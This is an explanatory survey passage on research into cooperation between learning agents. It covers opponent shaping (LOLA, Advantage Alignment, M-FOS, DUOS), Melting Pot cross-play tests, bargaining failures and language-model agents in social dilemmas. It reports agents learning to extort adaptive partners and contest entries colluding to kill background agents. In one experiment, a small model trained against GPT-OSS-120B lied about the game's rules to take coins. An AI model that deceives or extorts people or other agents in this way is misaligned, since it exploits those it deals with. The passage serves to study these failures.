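An agent does better by using LOLA, whichever method its co-player uses. An independent learner also gains from a LOLA co-player, but less than the co-player does. In a version of the coin game from the previous section, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

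### What LOLA requires

A basic LOLA agent has access to its co-player's parameters, which a rival would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate these parameters from the co-player's behaviour. In the coin game, these agents' share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% they would get by collecting coins indiscriminately.

LOLA also assumes a particular learning rule for the co-player. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA agents can also move away from stable points where learning ought to stop. Researchers have since proposed several corrections, including two listed in *LOQA* (2024). One makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent,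 and the other blends LOLA with a more stable method.

The method also scales badly with network size. The table of second derivatives ∇₁∇₂V₂ has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent, so for two networks with 10,000 parameters each it has 100 million entries. Programs can avoid writing out the full table, but they still have to estimate its effect from sampled games, and these estimates are noisy. Foerster and colleagues used small networks and batches of 4,000 games.

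### Advantage Alignment: responding to past treatment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a co-player without simulating its next update. They assume that the co-player learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses each action b in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ₂(s, b)). Q₂ is the return the co-player expects from the action, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions.

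The derivation starts from a choice the co-player made at some earlier step k. If agent 1's advantage at that step, A₁(k), is positive, the step went better than average for agent 1, so agent 1 benefits if the co-player makes the same choice more often. By the second assumption, the co-player will do so if Q₂ for that choice rises. Q₂ includes the co-player's later rewards, which depend partly on what agent 1 does at later steps. Agent 1's action at a later step t raises the value of the co-player's earlier choices if it is good for the co-player, meaning A₂(t) is positive, and lowers that value if it is harmful.

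Agent 1's action at step t therefore affects the co-player's incentive to repeat each of its earlier choices. Adding up these effects, with a discount for the time between the two steps, gives the number that replaces agent 1's ordinary advantage in training:

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · S, where S = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over all earlier steps k.

(The derivation is approximate, because it ignores the adjustment that makes the co-player's action probabilities add up to 1.)

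Take β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a single past step. Suppose agent 1 can now do something that costs it 1 and helps the co-player by 2, so A₁(t) = −1 and A₂(t) = 2. If the co-player treated agent 1 well in the past step, with an advantage of +1, then S = 0.9 and the total is

−1 + 1 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = −1 + 1.62 = 0.62.

The total is positive, so training makes the kind action more likely despite its cost. If the co-player treated agent 1 badly, so that the past advantage is −1, the total is −1 − 1.62 = −2.62, and training discourages the action far more strongly than its cost alone would.

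The formula also encourages an agent to punish its co-player even when doing so lowers its own reward. After bad treatment, an action that lowers agent 1's reward by 1 and the co-player's by 2 has a total of 0.62, the same as the kindness after good treatment. An agent trained this way learns to return harm as well as help. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

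The method needs only ordinary advantages and no second derivatives, so it works with standard algorithms such as PPO. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for larger groups, which adds up the advantages of all the other agents in place of A₂(t). Duque and colleagues tried the method on a seven-player game with apples that regrow only near other apples. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent shared the field with two agents that took as much as they could. On a scale where random play scores 0, the copies averaged 1.63, and no other algorithm got above 0.94. Following the rules of a contest based on this game, the researchers reported the best of ten trained agents, so the figure does not show how reliably the method works. (A later section covers its use with language models.)

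Agent 1 still needs to know its co-player's rewards to estimate A₂(t). In a bargaining game, Duque and colleagues made both sides' valuations public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO. They also prove that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so the method won't disturb a good equilibrium, but it also won't move two agents out of unconditional mutual defection.

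The evidence that Advantage Alignment learns tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker than it is for LOLA. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reproduced LOLA's results closely but could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's result in any of six training runs. The original code for the experiment is not public and the Advantage Alignment paper does not give the payoffs, so they rebuilt the method and tried two sets of payoffs. The failure may lie in their reconstruction. They did not test the seven-player result.

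### Extortion

A LOLA agent looks only one update ahead, but other methods train an agent to influence a co-player over many updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes one such method, M-FOS, in which a separate "meta-agent" learns to steer the co-player's learning. If the co-player is an independent learner, a shaper can often earn more than it would from mutual cooperation.

In the simplified example above, suppose agent 1 always defects after its co-player defects, and cooperates with probability 0.6 after its co-player cooperates. A co-player that always defects gets 0 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A co-player that maximises its own reward therefore learns to cooperate. Agent 1 then gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 per round, more than the 1 that each would get from mutual cooperation. This is extortion, where one player makes cooperation barely worthwhile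 for an adaptive co-player and keeps most of the gains.

One example is DUOS, a method from Lee and colleagues that learns a rule for updating an agent's policy after each 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and observations. A DUOS agent played 50 matches against an independent learner, with the payoffs from the first section (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection). By the end, the independent learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16%. Over all the matches, the DUOS agent averaged 3.96 per round and the independent learner 0.90, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection.

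DUOS achieved this by continually changing its policy. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy throughout, the independent learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds.

DUOS ended up cooperating almost all the time against a copy of itself. But during training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of the two copies' returns, which removes their conflict of interest. We can therefore infer little from this result about what purely self-interested shapers would do.

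*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how self-interested shapers might come to cooperate. Its agents have a memory that covers many games, while independent learners update their policies between games. Training credits each of the shapers' actions with its effect on later games as well as the current one. Shapers trained against independent learners learn to extort them. When two extortioners train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation by trying to shape its learning. On this account, a mixed population is essential because the independent learners give the shapers a reason to learn extortion, which keeps the shapers out of mutual defection.

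Two of the extortioners in the simplified example show why this is plausible. If they play each other without learning further, cooperation dies out because each returns only 60% of the other's cooperative moves. But an extra cooperative move lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises it by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in the next round, before discounting, so further learning pushes both to cooperate more. Cooperation may not last, however. If the agents also start cooperating after defections, they no longer give each other a reason to cooperate.

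Lee and colleagues also tested this method, again using their own reconstruction. They reproduced the shaping of independent learners but not the training in a mixed population.

### Cooperation from adapting within a game

The methods described above either build in an assumption about how the co-player learns or divide the agents into fast learners and slow shapers. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that neither is necessary. They use in-context learning, in which a network with a memory adapts to what has happened so far without changing its weights. Such an agent is a fast learner within each game, and because training changes its weights between games, it can also be a slow shaper.

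Their agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, with each payoff 2 higher than in Foerster and colleagues' game. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told whom they were facing and had to work it out from the moves.

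The researchers used two learning algorithms, both with small recurrent networks. One was A2C, a standard method for independent learning that is closely related to the A3C algorithm in the previous section. The other was their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the rewards and moves in a game, including the agent's own moves. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option, then shifts its predicted choice towards the option with the higher return. The games it plays this way become training data for the next version of the network.

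With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate, on average over ten training runs with different random starting values. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the proposed mechanism one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify the strategy it was facing during a game and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the frozen agent's tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
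3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Cooperation rose both within games and over the course of training.

In the full experiment, the fixed strategies make it worthwhile for agents to keep adapting during a game. Other learners can extort an agent that adapts, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Its extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. In the second step, the A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation pays. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but slightly less than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

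### Two ablations that ended in defection

Weis and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing one part of the set-up to see whether the result depended on it. In both, the agents ended in mutual defection.

In the first, the agents knew from the start whom they were facing. They received either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a signal that their co-player was another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to work out its co-player's strategy during the game. It can also keep a separate policy for other learners, so its games against them become ordinary independent learning.

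In the second, the researchers removed the fixed strategies and trained each agent only against another learner, so training no longer rewarded agents for adapting to different co-players. For PPI, they also replaced the initial training data, normally taken from games between random fixed strategies, with games of purely random moves. Only the A2C version therefore isolates the effect of the fixed strategies during training.

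The extortion account predicts both collapses, but a simpler explanation also fits them. Some of the random fixed strategies reward cooperation, so an agent that doesn't know whom it is facing has a reason to try cooperating and to continue if the co-player responds well. Two agents with this habit could cooperate without either attempting extortion.

Weis and colleagues have some evidence against the simpler explanation. Partway through training in the mixed population, agents of both kinds tried to extort each other early in a game, and cooperation increased afterwards. Extortion therefore probably plays a part in the full experiment, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the final cooperation depends on it.

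### Is this a scalable path to cooperation?

Weis and colleagues suggest that their results offer a "scalable and computationally efficient path" to cooperation. They argue that large language models already learn in context and train on data from many sources, so ordinary training with varied co-players might be enough. The method removes the main obstacles to scaling LOLA because it needs no second derivatives and no access to the co-player's parameters.

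However, the evidence comes from a single two-player game with two possible moves. Five random numbers are enough to define a fixed strategy in that game, so varied co-players are easy to generate. It is much less clear how to generate them for a negotiation or a shared software project, or how varied they would have to be.

The game's fixed length is another problem, because players who reason perfectly defect throughout a game with a known last round (see the first section). Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game for networks as small as theirs. These experiments don't show whether a more capable network would learn to count the rounds and defect near the end, which could make cooperation unravel as the agents improve.

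The agents cooperate with co-players that can put pressure on them, but they mostly defect when they identify a fixed strategy that doesn't reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. An unconditional cooperator would presumably fare badly against them. The second step of the mechanism demonstrates that an agent can learn to exploit a partner that adapts. The frozen agent in that experiment resembles a deployed language model, which can adapt during a conversation while its weights stay the same. Such a model could be extorted and have no opportunity to learn extortion in return.

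Mutual extortion also doesn't always end in cooperation. Lee and colleagues held a tournament that included M-FOS and SHAPER, another method that learns to shape its co-players. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these two earned 1.42 and 1.35 per round against each other, much closer to the 1 each would get for mutual defection than to the 3 for mutual cooperation. In Chicken, where both players get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash, M-FOS earned 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26.

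Lee and colleagues suggest that this happened because both had trained only against independent learners and so had learned mainly to exploit. Weis and colleagues' extortioners could train against each other, while the tournament entrants met only after their training had finished. Agents from different companies may well also meet only after training.

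## Cooperation with partners not met in training

Most of the experiments so far measured how well agents did with the partners they had trained with. Researchers call this a self-play score, although self-play strictly means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. A cross-play score measures how well agents from separate training runs do together, and it can differ greatly from the self-play score.

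In a game where two players each choose A or B and get 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't, a pair that trains together will settle on one letter and score 1. If half of all training runs end at A and half at B, pairs drawn from different runs average 0.5, because half of them always match and the rest never do. This problem can't be detected from self-play scores, since every pair scores 1 with its training partner, and longer training would only make each pair choose its own letter more consistently.

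An agent that has trained only with cooperative partners has not learned to handle any other kind. Du and colleagues list cooperation with strangers among the field's open challenges. They argue that an agent has to return cooperation from like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others, so it must work out whom it can trust.

### Melting Pot: the same game with unfamiliar players

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for cooperation with partners not met in training. It gives the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to work in both cases, alongside human drivers and competitors' cars.

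Each test, or scenario, combines a game with a background population, a fixed set of agents that the researchers trained beforehand. Developers can train their own "focal" agents in the game for as long as they like, but without access to the background population. In the test, the focal agents play with background agents and can no longer learn. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

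Scenarios are of three kinds. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, which tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority and may have to adapt to other agents' customs. Universalization mode has no background agents and uses copies of a single focal policy for every agent, to test what happens if everyone behaves that way.

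Building the background agents took less work than designing new games. Leibo and colleagues could reward the agents directly for the desired behaviour and then combine several learned behaviours with a short program. In Clean Up, a version of the river-cleaning game from an earlier section, one such agent cleans only while others are cleaning. The first release had 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 scenarios.

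The researchers then tested three learning algorithms, including A3C, training each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which all the players shared their rewards. Several agents that did well in training did badly in the tests. In versions of the Stag Hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky (a game about agreeing on one of two outcomes), the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well in self-play as the selfish versions, but with strangers they scored closer to an agent that moves at random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

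Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones overall, but in Clean Up only the prosocial versions learned to do significantly better than random play. Sharing rewards during training helped when some agent had to do work that earned it no reward of its own, but it hurt agents when an unfamiliar partner might exploit them.

Universalization mode, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, exposed another weakness. In a game where players run two chemical cycles, one algorithm did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but poorly in this mode, because its agents had specialised and each relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

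The main score covers only focal agents, so it doesn't measure their effect on background agents. Leibo and colleagues measured this effect separately and found that background agents earned more, on average, alongside the prosocial versions, even though those versions often had lower scores. The researchers suggested using background agents' returns as a secondary measure, since harm to these agents might indicate how trained agents would affect people.

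### The 2023 contest and its winner

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the suite, and a 2023 contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS used it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 people took part. The organisers chose four games: Clean Up; a Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players; a planting game in which players prefer different colours of berry; and Territory: Rooms, in which players claim walls. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios. For the final ranking, the organisers ran the entries of 23 teams on 51 held-back scenarios, and eight teams beat the best previously published result.

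The winning entry used rules its author had written separately for each game, with no learning. These included ways for focal agents to recognise one another. At the start of Territory: Rooms, each focal agent turned and fired its wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as an outsider. The agents then claimed walls, fired on outsiders they could reach, and from step 70 broke through walls to reach more territory. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others at the wall harvested apples.

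Another of the top six teams planned something similar for the planting game. It wanted its agents to turn blue, which was unpopular, so that they could tell teammates from opponents. But the team had mixed up red and blue in its software and noticed only on the last day.

These signals are conventions that strangers lack. The contest was meant to test cooperation with strangers, but it ended up rewarding agents for singling them out. In videos of the entries, two focal agents collude against the only background agent, killing it and then dividing the territory between them.

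Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low returns, especially when the entry used hand-written rules. The top two teams also ranked highly because of a few games and did very poorly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked entries game by game, used several measures of welfare, and made the final scenarios less like the practice ones. They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not allowed for hand-written entries.

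In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the contest scores reflected cooperative ability. They used labels for what each scenario demands of an agent, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept seven of these demands. Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. If the scenario makes that demand, the number is the entry's estimated ability to meet it. Otherwise, the number is the entry's baseline, which describes how well it does when that kind of cooperation is not required. For example, an entry with a baseline of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 at reciprocity has a predicted score of 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario with none of the demands, and 0.6 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.44 in one that demands only reciprocity.

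Higher-scoring entries had higher baselines, and some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries, including some with learned policies, gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter. The evidence is only suggestive, because some demands appear in only a few scenarios and the model predicted several entries poorly. The researchers also kept only demands associated with lower scores, which may explain part of the pattern.

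### Testing since the contest

According to Tešić and colleagues, Melting Pot had more than 50 games and 250 scenarios by 2025. Trivedi and colleagues considered it unsolved, with room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that training in such games takes either a long time or very large machines, with more than 1,000 processors in Melting Pot's case. They rebuilt nine games, mostly based on Melting Pot's, to run on graphics processors, and report training at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard software.

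SocialJax also measures cooperation separately from reward, by how much of the river the agents clean in Clean Up and how many apples are left in the apple-harvesting games. Guo and colleagues check that each game is a social dilemma by plotting the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector as the number of cooperating co-players rises.

Guo and colleagues list games, learning algorithms, speed tests and these measures of behaviour as their contributions, but not a collection of unfamiliar partners. Faster training should make cross-play easier because researchers can do many separate runs, but they still have to pair the resulting agents. Using Melting Pot doesn't guarantee a test with unfamiliar partners either. *CoDreamer* (2024), which presents a method for agents that communicate, trained and evaluated its agents in four Melting Pot games, but left out the test scenarios and gave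 all the agents one common reward. This was reasonable for studying communication, but the results don't show how the agents would do with unfamiliar partners.

The contest's organisers moved on to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the 2024 contest, in which an agent has to find out during the interaction what counts as cooperation in an unfamiliar setting.

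### Two cooperative agents that want different deals

Some of Melting Pot's background agents are free riders or aggressors, so an agent may score low there because of how its partners behave. Two agents can also fail to cooperate even when both are trying to.

Suppose two agents negotiate for two companies. One deal gives the first agent 4 and the second 2, and the other gives the first 2 and the second 4. They each name a deal at the same time, and a deal goes through only if both name it. Otherwise each gets 1. If each names the deal it prefers, both do worse than they would have under either deal.

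Each deal is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that alone switches to the other deal gets only 1. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let p be the probability that an agent insists on its favourite. Against such a partner, insisting pays 4 when the partner concedes and 1 when it insists, for an average of 4(1 − p) + p. Conceding pays 2 when the partner insists and 1 when it also concedes (each then names the deal the other prefers), for an average of 2p + (1 − p). These are equal when

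4 − 3p = 1 + p, so p = 3/4.

The agents then agree with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 37.5%, and each has an expected payoff of 4 − 3 × 3/4 = 1.75. An agent would get 2 by conceding to a partner that always insists, so each agent would do better with a guarantee of the worse deal than in this equilibrium.

If the agents coordinated using a coin toss they could both see, each would get 3 on average. But agents trained separately have no shared coin unless someone provides one, and they would also need to have learned to use it in the same way.

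*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls such games bargaining problems. These games have several Pareto-optimal equilibria, meaning no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off, and the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the example above, the players' positions mirror each other, so a fair coin toss is an obvious compromise. The paper focuses on games without this symmetry. In the simplest one, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently.

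The cooperative outcome here depends on the principle of fairness used. Always playing B gives the highest total payoff, 5. Always playing S gives the most to the player who gets less. Alternating between B and S gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, 4.5. Each principle is reasonable, and a developer could choose any of them in good faith.

### How the methods failed in cross-play

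Stastny and colleagues tested two methods that promote cooperation. One was LOLA, the opponent-shaping method from the previous section, which contains no explicit principle of fairness. The other was a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and a punishment policy that the agent switches to when it detects defection. They measured welfare in two ways, as the players' total reward and as that total minus a penalty for inequality, based on the formula of Hughes and colleagues.

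Agents from separate runs typically cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the coin game, which have a single obvious way to cooperate, but not in the bargaining games. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from March 2021, reports average payoffs per round for the repeated game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2.

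| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both maximising the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both penalising inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA agents lost about half their payoff when paired with agents trained separately. Nearly every training run had reached a good outcome, but the outcomes varied between runs. The tit-for-tat agents did well if their developers had chosen the same measure of welfare, and otherwise got nothing.

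In this small game, a tit-for-tat agent does not treat its partner's different choice as defection and has no way to respond to it, so one agent keeps playing B while the other keeps playing S.

Stastny and colleagues also built a bargaining version of the coin game in which the agents could do more damage. Two coins appear at a time. The players must act together to pick up one, and only the player of its colour can pick up the other. Always taking the joint coin gives the highest total reward but favours one player. A policy aimed at equality sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take its own coin. An agent trained to maximise the total reward classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

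This matters for safety because two developers can each build a cooperative agent, test it thoroughly with copies of itself, and still produce a conflict when the agents meet. The zeros in the table are a conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition, since both players would have been better off with either deal. Each agent is following a principle its developer could defend, and neither is selfish or malfunctioning. Making either agent follow its developer's idea of fairness more closely wouldn't help. The threat of punishment, which protects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can make things worse here if an agent mistakes disagreement for cheating.

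These are small two-player games, and the researchers chose the two welfare measures largely because standard learning methods can easily maximise them. The results therefore don't show how often real systems would disagree in this way. They do show that an algorithm's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no evidence that it will also succeed in bargaining.

### Remedies and what they cost

The developers could agree on a principle before training, which in the table is enough for the tit-for-tat agents to cooperate. But in the draft, Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination between developers to become impractical as systems grow more complex, and competitors may not want to coordinate. A shared principle may also not be enough, because in the bargaining games, agents with the same measure of welfare still did slightly worse in cross-play.

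Another remedy is to make the agents flexible. Stastny and colleagues gave their tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable principles instead of one. If such an agent notices that its partner is following another principle in its set, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only actions that no principle in its set can explain. Cross-play improved significantly even when only one of the two agents was flexible. In the repeated game with choices B and S, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no principle in common.

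Flexibility can put an agent at a disadvantage, though. In a version from the draft, the agents announce the sets of principles they accept before playing, then draw one at random from the overlap. If both accept either principle, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. If player 1 accepts only the highest total while player 2 stays flexible, player 1 gets 4. If player 2 accepts only the equal outcome while player 1 stays flexible, player 2 gets 2. If both narrow their sets, they get nothing. These payoffs make a game of Chicken, in which each developer gains by building a stubborn agent as long as the other does not. Flexibility has no such disadvantage in the simple matching game with A and B, because neither player cares which letter they settle on.

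Training against varied co-players, as in the previous section, may help an agent recognise what kind of partner it has met. Du and colleagues describe agents that use a new partner's past actions to sort it into one of several known types, then follow a policy suited to that type. This works only if the types cover the partners the agent meets. It also doesn't settle who should give way, since an agent that recognises a stubborn partner does best to concede, which rewards the partner's developer for making it stubborn.

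The flexible agents also depended on conditions that real negotiations rarely meet. They knew each other's rewards exactly, whereas companies often have reasons to misstate what they want. The researchers wrote the list of principles and the rule for switching between them by hand. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might learn to deliberate together about which principle to use. Even if the agents agreed on a list, they would need a way to choose from it. They could give each principle an equal chance, but each agent would prefer odds that favour its own, so they would have to bargain over the odds as well.

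## Language-model agents trained and tested in social dilemmas

The agents in the earlier sections began training with no knowledge of any game. A large language model already has tendencies from human writing and its developer's training, and it can read the rules of a game it has never played. Researchers study language-model agents (models that take actions, here in a game) in two ways. Some train a model further by reinforcement learning in the game and track how its play changes. Others use the model as released, describe the game in a prompt and record its choices. Both kinds of findings soon go out of date because developers replace their models within months.

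### Three games for training

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds with the payoffs from the first section. This game is probably in the models' training data, so the prompts leave out its name and label the two moves A and B.

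In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and each can see the other's valuations as well as its own. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their requests for an item add up to more than the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

The researchers designed Trust-and-Split, a game that adds conversation and private information. In each round, two agents divide ten coins, and each holds a rock, paper or scissors hand that the other can't see. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both say how many coins they want, and the same rule divides the coins. Both see the hands and the requests before the next round, so each can find out whether the other lied.

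The agents do best together if they are honest about their hands and leave all the coins to the winner. Each holds the winning hand about half the time, so each averages (100 + 0)/2 = 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, or 27.5 on average. If only one always asks for all ten, it averages 52.5, while its partner, who still leaves the coins to the winner, averages 25. Always asking for everything therefore raises an agent's average by 2.5 per round and lowers its partner's by 25, whatever the partner does.

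To train the models, Piche and colleagues had to estimate each move's advantage. GRPO, a common method for language models, has a model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the average. This takes too much computation in a long game, because each prompt includes the whole history so far and would need its own set of answers. The researchers instead had the agents play the whole game several times from the same random seed, a number that fixes chance events such as which hands are dealt. They estimated a move's advantage as the return from that round onwards, minus the average return from the same round onwards in the other games of the group. If four games return 40, 25, 25 and 10, the move in the first has an advantage of 40 − 20 = 20. All four games have the same deal, so the differences between their returns do not come from luck in the deal.

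### Ordinary training made the agents greedy

When each agent learned only from its own reward, every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' average rewards started above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and gradually fell to 1. This was the only game in which all the models clearly tended to cooperate at the start. In the other two, the Llama and Gemma models performed poorly at first and went straight to greedy play, while the Qwen models briefly earned more before their rewards fell again. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

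The researchers also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they set to low reasoning effort and did not train. After about 50 training steps, the small model was exploiting the large one in Trust-and-Split, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. One tactic was to misstate the rules. When the small model held scissors against rock, it would write that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in the transcript the researchers examined, it used its reasoning to do arithmetic but not to check the claim. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, ended similarly.

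The experiment shows that someone with repeated access to a fixed model can find its weak points by ordinary training, without looking for a particular trick. The small model had trained against the exact opponent it exploited, so the experiment does not show that any greedy agent would beat GPT-OSS-120B, or that the larger model would accept the lie if it reasoned for longer.

### What Advantage Alignment changed

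Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the method from an earlier section that teaches an agent to reciprocate good or bad treatment. For comparison, they trained some agents on the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split across eight training runs.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
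| Summed rewards with summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the summed rewards cooperate almost perfectly with each other but lose badly to greedy partners, much like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. Advantage Alignment agents gain less from cooperation but are better protected against greedy partners. They also took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new, self-interested agent against it, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more reward.

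Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where an agent first has to work out what counts as a defection.

Training was unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 is not typical of either group. The researchers tried one model outside the Qwen-2.5 family, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings. All three of its runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text.

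The Advantage Alignment experiments provide only weak evidence against the proposal by Weis and colleagues that ordinary training with varied co-players might be enough. Agents in these experiments played about half their games against older versions of themselves. When the researchers kept these opponents but removed the Advantage Alignment term, all the runs ended in greedy play. The evidence is weak because older copies of one agent are much less varied than the random strategies Weis and colleagues used.

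As in the original method, training requires the other agent's rewards, but the trained agent plays without them. A developer that trains copies of its own model has this information, but a competitor has no reason to disclose its agent's rewards.

### Observing models as they come

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early and much-used setting for observing language-model agents. Its agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that they can pollute. In each round they negotiate in ordinary language and then decide how much to take. The main measures are how many rounds the resource lasts and the share of runs in which it survives to the end.

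Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, ran GovSim with groups of four agents for up to 12 rounds. When no agent was instructed to misbehave, groups of GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini sustained the resource in every run. Llama-3.1-405B did so in 80% of runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 20%, while groups of Mistral-7B exhausted it in about one round. The researchers then gave one of the four agents a plan for uncooperative behaviour, such as secret overfishing or panic buying, which a separate program revised as the conversation went on. With this agent in the group, the resource survived in only 20% of GPT-5-mini runs and in no GPT-4.1-mini runs.

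GovSim requires negotiation, planning and arithmetic, so when a group fails, it is hard to tell which of these skills it lacked. Later researchers have mostly used simpler games where they can calculate what a self-interested agent should do.

### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile. It tested them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other may share the returns, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In this last game, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it also takes 2 from the other, so each wants to name a price just below the other's.

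The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o from May 2024, and Qwen3-30B. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. In a single game with no further arrangement, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but it sometimes recognised that one action was better and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation is poor evidence of goodwill.

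The researchers then added four kinds of arrangement.

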